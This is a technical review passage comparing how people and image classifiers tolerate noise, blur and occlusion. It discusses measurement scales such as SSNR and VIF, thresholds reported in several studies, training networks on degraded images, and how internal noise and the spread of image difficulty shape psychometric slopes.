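Changing from SSNR to the plain ratio of the two weights, *y* = *x*/(1 − *x*), shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Suppose that on the SSNR axis observer A has a threshold of 0.25 and a slope of 3 at that threshold, while observer B has a threshold of 0.50 and a slope of 5. On the ratio axis the thresholds become 0.33 and 1.00, so their order is unchanged, but B now needs three times as much signal as A instead of twice as much. Dividing each slope by *g*′(*x*) = 1/(1 − *x*)² gives 3/1.78 = 1.69 for A and 5/4 = 1.25 for B, so B's curve is steeper on the SSNR axis but A's is steeper on the ratio axis. Claims about who tolerates more noise still hold after a change of this kind, but claims about how much more, or about whose accuracy collapses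 faster, hold only on the stated scale.

Jang and colleagues faced a related problem when they compared pixel noise with a cloudy noise, in which neighbouring pixels are alike. People had more trouble with the cloudy noise, while most of the networks had more trouble with the pixel noise. The team acknowledge that an SSNR of 0.3 need not be the same amount of noise in both, but argue that the contrast between people and networks would remain under any method of mixing. That is a little too strong, because a method that made the cloudy noise stronger or weaker by a constant factor could change which type people found harder. It would not change the ratio of the networks' average threshold to the human one, which, measured as *w*/(1 − *w*), was about 3.4 in pixel noise and 1.8 in cloudy noise. But a less regular rescaling of the cloudy-noise axis alone could make the two ratios equal. Only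 the order within each type of noise, with people tolerating more than the standard networks, holds under every increasing rescaling.

### Visual change

All these scales assign every photograph the same level of degradation at a given setting. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that this doesn't work for brightness, because the same increase makes a dark photograph easier to see and washes out a bright one. A curve pooled across photographs and plotted against the brightness setting mixes images that have improved with images that have nearly disappeared, so its threshold doesn't describe either group.

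They proposed measuring the effect on each image instead, using visual information fidelity (VIF), an established measure of image quality. VIF splits the degraded image and the original into bands of coarse and fine detail. It treats the degradation in each band as a loss of contrast plus added noise, and the human visual system as a further source of noise. It then estimates how much information about the scene reaches the viewer from each image, and divides the estimate for the degraded image by that for the original.

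For a single patch in a single band, with signal variance *s*², contrast multiplied by *a*, added noise of variance *d*² and visual noise of variance *v*², the ratio is

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log\left(1 + \dfrac{a^2 s^2}{d^2+v^2}\right)}{\log\left(1 + \dfrac{s^2}{v^2}\right)}$$

The full measure sums the numerator and denominator separately over all patches and bands, then divides. For a single patch where *s*² is 15 times *v*², halving the contrast gives a VIF of 0.56, adding noise with four times the variance of the visual noise gives 0.50, and doubling the contrast gives 1.48. VIF can exceed 1 when a change makes an image clearer.

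In the form that Shen and colleagues use, visual change is

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\; 1-\text{VIF})$$

so it runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, when nothing of the original remains. The first version by Hu and colleagues also set it to 0 when a second quality measure judged the change invisible. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a trace of frost on a photograph gives 0.005, and heavier coatings give 0.71 and 0.96. To draw a curve, they apply a corruption at random strengths, compute the visual change of each resulting image, sort the images into narrow bins and work out the accuracy in each bin. A smooth curve that can only fall then joins the points.

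This measure handles brightness better than the raw setting does. The washed-out photograph moves to the right, and the dark one that became clearer goes to zero. But untouched and improved images are then both at zero, so the curve cannot show any benefit from brightening.

The conversion from noise level or blur width to visual change also differs from image to image, so switching to visual change can reverse the order of two observers on a pooled curve. The table shows an invented example with three photographs and ten noise levels. It gives the last level at which each observer still recognises each photograph. The final column gives the median of the three, where pooled accuracy falls from two thirds to one third.

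| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Pooled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual change per noise step | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | |
| Observer A, in noise steps | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Observer B, in noise steps | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Observer A, in visual change | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Observer B, in visual change | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

B tolerates more noise steps and A tolerates more visual change, although neither has changed any answers. On any single photograph, the order is the same on both scales, because each photograph has only one conversion between them. Pooling the photographs causes the reversal. Neither scale is wrong, since one matches images by the amount of noise added and the other by the amount of information lost.

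Shen and colleagues' human data provide a test of whether equal amounts of visual change make images equally hard for people to recognise. If so, people's curves for all 14 corruptions should coincide. The curves for four kinds of noise agreed within their margins of error, and so did those for five kinds of blur. The rest differed, with accuracy starting to fall at different points and at different rates. So a visual change of 0.8 from one kind of noise is comparable with 0.8 from another, but not necessarily with 0.8 from blur or frost. This is not very surprising, since researchers validated VIF against people's opinions of image quality, and a picture of a dog can look terrible and still be easy to recognise.

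There is even less reason to expect such a scale to suit classifiers. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tested four quality measures on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to see how well each predicted whether a network would classify an image correctly. Each measure's score was the chance that its predictions ranked a correctly classified image above a misclassified one, so a useless measure would score 0.5. For the network ConvNeXt-B, the four measures scored between 0.48 and 0.57, while the confidence of a different network, Swin-B, scored between 0.77 and 0.83. VIF was not among the four, and it has the advantage that it can compare each image with the clean original. Still, the result suggests that a scale built around human judgement may sort images poorly by their difficulty for a network. The network's curve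 would then look shallow partly because of the scale used for the axis.

### How much of the scale a test covers

Visual change can be used to check which levels of degradation a benchmark includes. Shen and colleagues divided the scale into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. For Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C covered 56.4% of the range and missed both ends, while their own test set covered 97.4%. (These figures equal 22/39 and 38/39, apparently because the last bin can hold only images with a visual change of exactly 1.) ImageNet-C covered less because it uses five fixed strengths instead of random ones, even though it has 250,000 images per corruption and their set has 50,000.

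Across the nine corruptions that the two tests share, ImageNet-C's coverage ranged from 33.3% for motion blur and glass blur to 59.0% for brightness. The other test's coverage ranged from 59.0% for shot noise, which imitates the graininess of low light, to 100% for brightness and frost. Shot noise had the lowest coverage because its strength grows exponentially with the setting, so random settings rarely produce mild noise. Over the uncovered range, the fitted curve relies on the known accuracy for clean images and on interpolation.

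Gaps in coverage can affect rankings. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but the newer one is ahead when Shen and colleagues average accuracy evenly over the whole scale. Another pair switches order. SIN was trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, and SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs. SIN does better on ImageNet-C but worse on the full scale. Shen and colleagues attribute these differences to the missing mild images. That is plausible, but the new average also weights the levels and groups the images differently, and the comparison does not separate these effects. Reweighting ImageNet-C's own images by visual change would help separate them. One broken tie and one reversal among 21 models also do not show that rankings change often.

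### Occlusion

Occlusion is usually measured as the fraction of the object that is hidden, which is the number of covered object pixels divided by the total number of object pixels. Calculating it requires an outline of the object, because covering 20% of the picture may hide all of a small bird or none of it. The fraction does not indicate which part of the object is hidden.

Visual change does not solve this. Hu and colleagues note that VIF applies to degradations that act locally like a loss of contrast plus Gaussian noise. A plain grey patch might just qualify as a total loss of contrast, but a patterned sticker also adds structure. VIF also measures the amount of information regardless of what it depicts. Detailed grass behind a dog can contribute more to the score than the dog's smooth head, so hiding the grass could produce the larger measured change.

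A more promising measure is how much of the part of the image used for recognition is hidden. In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues had 20 people mark the parts of 800 photographs that they had relied on to recognise the object as it emerged from noise. For the networks, the researchers traced each decision back to the pixels that contributed most. On nearly clean images, with an SSNR of 0.8 or more, the networks' regions matched people's well. In heavier noise, only a network trained on noisy images still matched them reliably. A scale based on the human regions would therefore measure degradation for people, and could rate a cover as harmless even when it hides the pixels a classifier uses.

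It is probably better to keep the plain fraction hidden as the measure, place the covers at random, and show people and classifiers the same covered images. The pooled curve will be shallower than the curve for any one arrangement because each level mixes easy and hard positions, but the mixture is the same for both observers. If they still differ at equal fractions, one possible reason is that they rely on different parts of the object, which is a real difference between them rather than an artifact of the measure.

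### A model's own confidence as the axis

Psychometric functions can be fitted even when the images haven't been degraded. In *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025) fitted them to CytoDiffusion, a system that sorts microscope images of blood cells into ten classes. Some cells are harder to identify than others, but there was no blur width or noise level to put on the axis. They wanted to judge the system's confidence and note that there is no reliable real-world ground truth for it, so they used the confidence itself as the measure of signal strength.

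CytoDiffusion computes an error for each class and picks the class with the smallest error. Its confidence is the gap between the two smallest errors, rescaled from 0 to 1. The team fitted a curve to accuracy on 1,000 test images with the Bayesian method of Schütt and colleagues, fixing the guess rate at 1/10. The curve fitted very well, and the team concluded that the system's uncertainty comes mostly from the images, as it would for an ideal observer.

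The good fit shows only that accuracy rises smoothly with confidence. A system that perceived every cell poorly could produce an equally good curve if it reported low confidence when it was guessing. The position of the curve is also partly arbitrary. If a second system gave identical answers but reported the square of the first one's confidence, an image at 0.8 would move to 0.64 and the threshold would shift with it. Each system in effect supplies its own *g*, so thresholds and widths measured this way cannot be compared across systems. Deltadahl and colleagues also fitted a curve for a standard image classifier against its own confidence, which they computed from a different quantity. The dip in the classifier's accuracy at high confidence is informative, because no rescaling that preserves the order of confidence values could remove it, but its threshold is not on the same scale as CytoDiffusion's.

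The CytoDiffusion study used model confidence as the axis more safely when it plotted the accuracy of six human experts against CytoDiffusion's confidence. Each image then has the same position for all six experts, so the order of their thresholds would survive any increasing rescaling of the axis. This axis separated the experts' abilities better than their own average confidence did. It still would not be fair for comparing the experts with CytoDiffusion, because it places the images according to what that system finds hard. Using the confidence of a third, independent model would at least avoid ranking the images by the judgement of one of the systems or people being compared. However, Drenkow and Unberath's results suggest that this confidence would track what other networks find hard, and nobody has shown that it tracks equally well what people find hard.

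## Thresholds: how much blur, noise and occlusion people and classifiers tolerate

The thresholds for noise are the best measured, because Jang and colleagues tested people and networks on the same photographs, measured noise on the same SSNR scale, and fitted the same function to both sets of answers. Studies of blur and occlusion mostly report accuracy at a few fixed levels, so they give only a rough estimate of the threshold.

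### Noise

In the first experiment of Jang and colleagues, 20 people sorted 800 greyscale photographs into 16 categories, such as owls and teapots. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds at one of ten noise levels, from an SSNR of 0.05 to 0.75. Each person completed one session with pixel noise and one with cloudy noise, and half began with pixel noise. Eight networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, classified all 800 photographs at 20 noise levels. The networks had been trained on clean photographs from ImageNet's training set, and the test photographs came from its validation set.

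The researchers fitted a logistic function with four parameters to each observer's scores and read off the SSNR at 50% correct. The average thresholds were:

| | Pixel noise | Cloudy noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People could name half of the objects when the photograph made up a quarter of the mixture and the rest was pixel noise. To do as well, the networks needed the photograph to make up more than half. Most networks' accuracy fell sharply as the photograph's share of the mixture (the SSNR) dropped from 0.6 to 0.4, while people's accuracy fell much less. The networks matched people on clean images, so an accuracy test on clean images alone would have missed these differences.

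People needed more signal in cloudy noise than in pixel noise, by 0.06 on average, while seven of the eight networks needed more in pixel noise. The paper's test statistic implies that the difference for people had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across participants, so nearly all of them must have needed more signal in cloudy noise.

We learn more about the networks from this reversal than from the overall gap. A network might need more signal for many ordinary reasons, such as too little training or a poor rule for combining its classes, and most of these should raise both thresholds. An observer who works just as people do but needs 1.7 times as much signal in every condition would have thresholds of 0.43 in pixel noise and 0.54 in cloudy noise. The networks' actual thresholds are almost exactly the other way round, so the networks cannot simply be weaker versions of a human observer.

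The order also suggests that the standard networks pooled information over small areas badly, even though every one of their early layers combines neighbouring pixels. In pixel noise, the error in each pixel is independent of the errors in its neighbours, so averaging a block of 5 by 5 pixels cuts the noise's standard deviation to a fifth while preserving the object's coarse shape. At the human threshold, that would reduce the noise from about 32 grey levels to about 6. In cloudy noise, neighbouring pixels have similar errors, so averaging removes little. An observer that pools information over small areas should therefore cope better with pixel noise than with cloudy noise, as people do.

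As the discussion of scales showed, generating the cloudy noise differently could move its thresholds and perhaps change the order. But the pooling argument gives some reason to expect the human order, and so do brain scans that Jang and colleagues made of eight people. At the same SSNR of 0.4, activity in most of the visual areas they examined distinguished objects better in pixel noise than in cloudy noise.

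### Training networks on noise

Jang and colleagues then retrained VGG-19 on noisy photographs. Training at a single noise level made it more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on clean ones, so they combined clean and noisy photographs, using both kinds of noise at SSNRs from 0.2 to 0.99. They trained the network on 20,800 photographs of the 16 categories and tested it on the same 800 images as before.

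Like people, the retrained network had a lower threshold in pixel noise than in cloudy noise, but both its thresholds were lower than those of all 20 participants. Retraining had made the pattern of its thresholds more human while also making it surpass people in both kinds of noise, so a network can become more like people in pattern without matching their threshold levels.

An analysis of the network's layers supports the pooling explanation. For each layer, the researchers found the SSNR at which its responses to the noisy and clean versions of an image had a correlation of 0.5. In the standard network, this value rose from layer to layer, so later layers tolerated less noise. After retraining, it fell steadily across layers for pixel noise and stayed almost flat for cloudy noise. One would expect this pattern if successive layers had learned to average independent errors over increasingly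 large areas.

A network trained on only one kind of noise improved mainly on that kind. But a version of VGG-19 trained on noisy images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes also did better than the standard version on 102 real photographs of vehicles in bad weather.

Thresholds also depend on the task, so the networks' threshold of 0.5 for objects does not describe how much noise they tolerate in general. *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance* (Jeon, Parde and Tong, 2024) tested people on photographs of ten celebrities in pixel noise, again shown for 200 milliseconds. People's threshold was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for objects in the earlier experiment. For a version of AlexNet trained on faces it was 0.25, compared with 0.5 for networks on objects. The gap between people and networks shrank from 0.24 to 0.08. Guessing is slightly easier with ten choices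 than with 16, but this lowers the value of *F* needed for 50% correct only from 0.47 to 0.44. A likelier reason for the lower thresholds is that recognising faces depends more on coarse structure, which pixel noise damages least.

### Blur

Standard networks also tolerate blur poorly, and mixed training helps here too. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) collected 6,817 answers online from 170 people, using the 16-category task. The photographs were 224 pixels wide, and some were blurred with a σ of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. By the formula given earlier, these blurs halve contrast at about 10, 5 and 3 cycles per picture.

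They trained AlexNet from scratch on four different diets of images:

- **Sharp only.** Accuracy dropped steeply when the test images were strongly blurred.
- **Blurred only, with σ at 4 pixels.** The network did well at blurs close to 4 pixels and badly elsewhere, including on sharp images.
- **Blurred at first, then gradually sharper.** This imitates the way a baby's eyesight improves, but it gave hardly any more tolerance than sharp images alone.
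- **Half sharp and half blurred throughout.** The network stayed accurate from sharp images to strong blur, and its scores followed people's closely.

Jang and Tong (2024) report in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* that networks trained on gradually sharpening images learn to recognise blurred objects early on, then lose the ability once sharper images let them rely on fine detail. People keep this ability, perhaps because they continue to see blurred things throughout their lives.

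The human scores in the Yoshihara study are fairly precise. Each condition had roughly 1,100 answers, which gives a standard error of at most 1.5 percentage points if the answers were independent. However, only three blur levels lie between the clean image and the end of the curve, so the study can show that the mixed network resembles people over a wide range of blur, but not exactly where either threshold lies. The size of the blur on the retina also varied, as in Shen and colleagues' online study.

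Jang and Tong trained eight networks on a mix of sharp and blurred images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They based the "weak" version of the mix on how often everyday objects are out of focus just before people look at them, which they estimated from recordings of people ordering coffee, making sandwiches and walking about. About 69% of these training images were sharp, and most of the rest had a blur σ of only 1 pixel. The "strong" version used σ values of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often, to imitate the poor resolution of vision away from the centre of gaze. Blur of 8 pixels impairs human recognition but does not abolish it.

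Training on blur improved accuracy on 14 of 19 types of degradation in an extended version of ImageNet-C. Training on strong blur helped with every type of pixel noise, although the networks had never trained on noise. It did not help with lower contrast or with simulated fog, frost and snow. On the 17 human comparison tests that Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021, only one of which used blurred images, the blur-trained networks were more accurate and agreed better with people.

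Blur training may help networks recognise noisy images because pixel noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, whereas photographs have most of their contrast in coarse structure. A network that relies on coarse structure is therefore less affected by the noise. Jang and Tong found that strong blur training did shift networks' responses towards lower spatial frequencies. When they later trained networks on pixel noise, however, recognition of blurred objects improved only slightly.

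Blur training is a more interesting explanation of human robustness than noise training, because everyone has plenty of experience with blur but few people have much with pixel noise. It is not a full explanation, though. Yoshihara and colleagues found that people recognised images with only a narrow band of detail better than the mixed network did, especially when the band contained fine detail. A network can therefore follow the human blur curve and still use the remaining information differently from people.

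Newer models have not entirely removed the human advantage in heavy blur. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped the degradations in the 2021 human data of Geirhos and colleagues by how much they lowered human accuracy, and compared people with three families of model. Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and VGG-19, apply the same small filters across the whole image. Vision transformers split the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn to match images with text.

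The models were typically more accurate than people on images that people found almost as easy as the originals. Under blur strong enough to greatly reduce human accuracy, people were often more accurate than the models, and convolutional networks did badly. The curves can therefore cross, and when they do, whether people or models appear more robust depends on the accuracy level chosen as the threshold. A model might appear more robust than people at a threshold of 90% correct but less robust at 50%. Only four people contributed to each condition, so the exact crossing point is uncertain.

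### Occlusion

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed people randomly chosen parts of 325 objects from five categories (animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles) for 25 to 150 milliseconds. People were right 80% of the time with 35% of the object visible and 59% of the time with 10% visible.

Chance in this task is 20%, so the halfway point between guessing and a perfect score is 60%. People reached 60% with about a tenth of the object showing. They did better when the missing parts were behind a visible black surface than when they were simply absent, presumably because people could see why the parts were missing.

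These figures hold only if people have time to process the image. When a noise mask followed the picture, accuracy on partial objects dropped sharply for exposures of up to 100 milliseconds, while accuracy on whole objects dropped only at the shortest exposures. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising a partial object needs the brain's backward and sideways connections. The human occlusion threshold used in comparisons with networks can therefore change a lot depending on the procedure.

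The networks in that study, which included AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, did about as well as people on whole objects but worse whenever less than 40% of the object was visible. Tang and colleagues had added a final classifier to each network and trained it only on whole objects. In a separate experiment, they found that people also coped well with missing parts in unfamiliar shapes. This weakens the objection that people do better because they have seen half-hidden animals and chairs all their lives, though they still bring a general experience of occlusion to any new shape.

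Adding connections between units within one of AlexNet's last layers restored much of the lost accuracy. These connections moved the network's response to a partial object towards a stored response to a whole one. Tang and colleagues stored a pattern for each whole object, so the result shows that such a mechanism can work but is weaker evidence that it would work for new objects.

Two further experiments with older networks agree with this one. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) hid vehicles behind artificial covers. People did much better than AlexNet and VGG when most of the vehicle was hidden. Keshvari and colleagues cut photographs into square tiles and greyed out every other tile, which reduced human accuracy only a little but VGG-16's a lot. Yoshihara and colleagues repeated the tile test on their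 blur-trained networks and found no improvement, so tolerance of blur and of occlusion seem to be largely separate abilities in these networks.

In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues criticise the 2019 vehicle experiment for using only 500 test images, five kinds of vehicle, unrealistic occluders and networks that were already outdated. They built a larger test from frames of real videos, with 23 object classes and natural occluders, and had 20 people classify some of the images. Vision transformers were only modestly less accurate than people. The models did much worse than people when the object was behind a fence or foliage and showed through many small gaps, and convolutional networks were affected most.

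This is a substantial change from the earlier results, but it does not give a new threshold because the test has only three levels: nothing hidden, up to half hidden and more than half hidden. The last level includes both objects that are easy to recognise and objects that are almost completely hidden, so two observers with equal scores at this level could differ a great deal when 90% of the object is covered.

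### Practice and differences between people

Human thresholds can also change with practice. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) gave 20 people about four hours of practice identifying objects in pixel noise. In each of 800 training trials, a new photograph slowly emerged from the noise until the participant stopped it and chose one of 16 categories. Over four sessions, participants answered at lower and lower SSNRs, while their accuracy stayed at about 90%.

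The researchers used QUEST, the adaptive procedure described earlier, to measure each person's threshold before and after training. Each time, they showed 48 new photographs for 200 milliseconds each and set the criterion at 57% correct. Thresholds were clearly lower after training. Since all the test images were new, people had learned something more general than the look of particular photographs.

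The second experiment helps to rule out the possibility that people improved between tests merely by getting used to the test. Sixteen people practised only with animals and another 16 only with inanimate objects. All 16 in the animal group improved on animals, and 13 of the 16 in the other group improved on inanimate objects. Neither group improved reliably on the categories it had not practised, although familiarity with the test or a general skill at ignoring noise should have helped with both. The difference between practised and unpractised categories was statistically clear in the animal group but only marginal in the other.

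After six standard networks were trained on noisy versions of the same 800 photographs, their average threshold was lower than that of people before practice, but not reliably different from that of people after practice. Some of the network's lead in the 2021 study may therefore have reflected practice rather than a better way of recognising objects, because that network had trained extensively in noise and the 20 people it beat had not.

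It is hard to say how much, because the networks in the two studies also had different amounts of practice. The 2021 network trained on 20,800 photographs, 26 times as many as the networks and people had in 2025. With only six networks and 20 people, the lack of a reliable difference does not establish that the two groups were equal.

The second experiment also shows that the starting point matters when comparing how people and networks learn. Standard networks trained on noisy animals improved a lot on animals and somewhat on inanimate objects, whereas people improved only on the categories they had practised. Jang and Tong then trained networks in moderate noise until the networks were about as accurate as people were before practice. Further training helped these networks only with the practised categories. A network that starts at the human threshold may therefore also respond to practice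 as people do, although this evidence covers only one kind of noise.

People also differ before any practice, partly because of age. Jang and colleagues cite research in which children became much better at recognising objects in pixel noise between the ages of three and five, and adults did better than children. A human threshold is therefore best treated as a distribution for people of a given age and amount of practice, and a model is best judged by where it falls in that distribution.

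Data from 20 participants give only a coarse test of whether a network lies outside the normal human range. If the network were another draw from the same population, it would have the lowest threshold of the 21 observers about 5% of the time. Beating all 20 people is therefore fair evidence that it lies outside the range, but a threshold between the best and the average person's is no evidence of a difference.

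### Where people and models stand now

Standard networks from before about 2020 account for most of the large human advantages described so far, and they are a poor guide to what models can do now. Blur and noise have also become weaker tests of how models handle unfamiliar conditions, because models now learn from huge collections of web images that already contain both. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to get around this. It uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, each at five strengths:

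- **Mosaic** replaces tiles of the photograph with small pictures of similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the photograph as short coloured strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the photograph sideways and displaces its colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- **Geometric shapes** and **stickers** cover the photograph with shapes or with patches of other photographs.

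The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Li and colleagues list detailed results for 16 image classifiers, and the "best classifier" column shows the highest score among them for each distortion.

| | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | Best classifier | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
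| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |

ResNet-50, which many of the older comparisons used, is far below the average person on every distortion and close to guessing on stickers. The best classifiers are roughly level with the best people on glitched images and vertical lines, slightly behind on mosaics and far ahead on the other three. The multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (language models that also accept images) beat the best person on the two kinds of occlusion and the checkerboard but not on the rest.

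The close results deserve some caution. Each participant saw 300 images in each of two distortions, so the best person on any one distortion is the best of only about six, while the best classifier is the best of 16. On vertical lines the classifier leads by 2.9 points, about one standard error of the person's score, and a seventh participant might well have done better. This doubt doesn't apply to geometric shapes, where the best classifier scores twice as high as the best person.

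As with ImageNet-C, these averages depend on the chosen distortion strengths and can hide points where the human and model curves cross. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, would fall to chance. With the vertical-line distortion, the best person beat every model at the highest strength, although the best classifier had the higher average.

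The occlusion results reverse the older ones. Stickers hid an average of 82% of the object, ranging from about 66% at the mildest level to 92% at the strongest. After correction for guessing, the average person recognised about 24% of these images. In the experiment of Tang and colleagues, people recognised 49% after the same correction, with 90% of the object hidden. Part of the difference must come from the categories, since telling a face from a vehicle is easier than telling a cat from a dog. But stickers also add misleading fragments of other objects, whereas Tang and colleagues only removed parts. The fraction hidden is evidently not enough to predict what people can recognise.

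Some of the models' lead may also come from the background. Li and colleagues suggest that certain vision transformers use cues from the scene still visible between the stickers. Water, for instance, would favour "boat" even with the boat almost covered. If so, these models can classify a mostly hidden object without recognising its visible parts, and their advantage should shrink on images with the background removed.

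The distorted images contained far more usable information than the low scores of people and ordinary models suggest. After Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on the same six distortions, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and it reached 90% even at the highest distortion strength. The participants had no similar practice, but the experiments on noise suggest that they would have improved with it too.

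GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the studies of multimodal models from 2026 do not compare models with people as directly. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tests four open models, including InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, on questions about pictures. The models answered correctly on 92% to 94% of clean inputs. When they had only the picture to go on, their accuracy declined gently under moderate blur and broke down under heavy blur. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would have done the same.

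*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracks three models on twelve benchmarks as blur increases. In one example, a model answers correctly at every blur level. A model that does this may be guessing the answer from the wording of the question. Its blur curve would then be flat, and it would seem to tolerate any amount of blur without recognizing anything in the image. The balanced 16-way task avoids this problem because the question is the same for every image.

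Two other studies from 2026 tested people, but on different tasks. In *DistortBench* (2026), people and models identified the type of distortion rather than the object. The human majority vote was right on 65.7% of the images, the best of 18 models scored 61.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. The human figure comes from only 233 images and has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the human lead over the best model is uncertain. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) tested 165 people online with partly covered images. They were 87.1% correct in one of the covered conditions, and a plain black cover made no reliable difference. But that score combines "same" and "different" judgements, so it cannot be placed on a 16-way curve, and the study used standard models trained on ImageNet.

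## Slope, and the source of randomness in a classifier's answers

When people answer inconsistently about the same faint photograph, psychophysicists attribute this to internal noise, meaning variability in the observer rather than in the picture. An ordinary classifier has no internal noise, yet its fitted curves rise gradually, much as human curves do. The classifier's gradual rise must come from something else, which affects what we can infer from a difference in slope.

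### One image gives a step

When one photograph is mixed with one fixed pattern of noise and the SSNR rises from 0 to 1, a person who sees each mixture many times is right more and more often, so the proportion correct follows an S-shaped curve. A classifier is either right every time or wrong every time at each level. In the simplest case, its curve is a step at the image threshold, the signal level at which that image becomes recognisable. But a classifier may also be right at 0.35, wrong at 0.40 and right again from 0.45, since more signal is not guaranteed to improve its answer.

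The smooth curve appears only when a researcher pools many images. If the classifier recognises 30 of 100 images at one level and 60 at the next, its accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, although it never recognised any one image 60% of the time. The slope of the curve shows how much the images differ in difficulty for the classifier.

The source of these differences depends on the type of degradation. Gaussian blur of a given width always turns a photograph into the same blurred image, so a classifier's blur curve is gradual only because photographs differ. With noise, the random pattern also matters, because one pattern may hide a dog's ears while another leaves them visible. The position of the cover matters in the same way for occlusion. A researcher could get a smooth noise curve from one photograph by drawing hundreds of noise patterns, but could not get a smooth blur curve from one photograph.

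### How internal noise flattens a curve

Suppose that the image thresholds *T* in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σᵢ. On each trial, internal noise adds a random amount *e* to the signal *x*, with mean zero and standard deviation σₙ. The observer recognises the image when *x* + *e* exceeds *T*. Leaving guesses and lapses aside, the chance of recognising one particular image is

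$$F_{\text{one image}}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-T}{\sigma_n}\right)$$

which becomes a step as σₙ shrinks to zero. For an image picked at random from the set, recognition requires *x* to exceed *T* − *e*. If the noise is independent of the thresholds, the variances of *T* and *e* add, so the pooled curve is

$$F_{\text{pooled}}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_n^2}}\right)$$

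Internal noise leaves the midpoint at μ but makes the curve shallower. The slope at the midpoint is 0.399 divided by the total spread, √(σᵢ² + σₙ²).

For example, suppose σᵢ is 0.08 for both a person and a classifier, and the person's σₙ is 0.06. The person's total spread is √(0.0064 + 0.0036) = 0.10, while the classifier's is 0.08. Their slopes are 4.0 and 5.0, so the classifier's curve is 1.25 times as steep. A researcher might conclude that the classifier fails more suddenly as images degrade, even though every image could have the same threshold for both.

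Equal slopes can also mislead. A classifier without internal noise matches this person's slope only if its image thresholds have a spread of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the person. The curves would then match even though difficulty varies more from image to image for the classifier.

The ratio of the slopes also depends on the test images. In the table, the person's internal noise stays at 0.06 and only the spread of the image thresholds changes. That spread is the same for both observers.

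| Spread of image thresholds | Person's total spread | Classifier's total spread | Classifier's slope relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.02 | 3.16 |
| 0.08 | 0.100 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.16 | 1.07 |

The classifier's curve would look three times as steep as the person's on a carefully matched set of photographs, but the two would look nearly equally steep on a very mixed set. Rescaling the axis can also change which observer has the steeper curve.

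### Showing every image twice

Presenting the same stimuli more than once can separate the two sources of spread. White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, used this method, called a double-pass experiment, to study depth perception. Three people saw pairs of small patches from natural scenes in 3D and judged whether the second patch was nearer or farther than the first. Each person completed 10,000 different trials, then repeated them all.

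Their model divides the quantity behind each decision into a part that depends on the images, which is the same on both passes, and an internal part that changes each time. In the notation used here, the correlation between the passes is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_n^2}$$

or 0.64 for the person in the example. Researchers see only the answers, so they have to estimate ρ from how often the two answers agree. At the midpoint of the curve, the chance of the same outcome on both passes is

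$$P(\text{same}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

This gives 72% for the example, compared with 100% for a deterministic classifier and 50% for an observer whose answers depend only on internal noise. Near the top of the curve, most pairs of answers agree simply because both are right, so White and Burge accounted for accuracy at each level when they estimated ρ by maximum likelihood.

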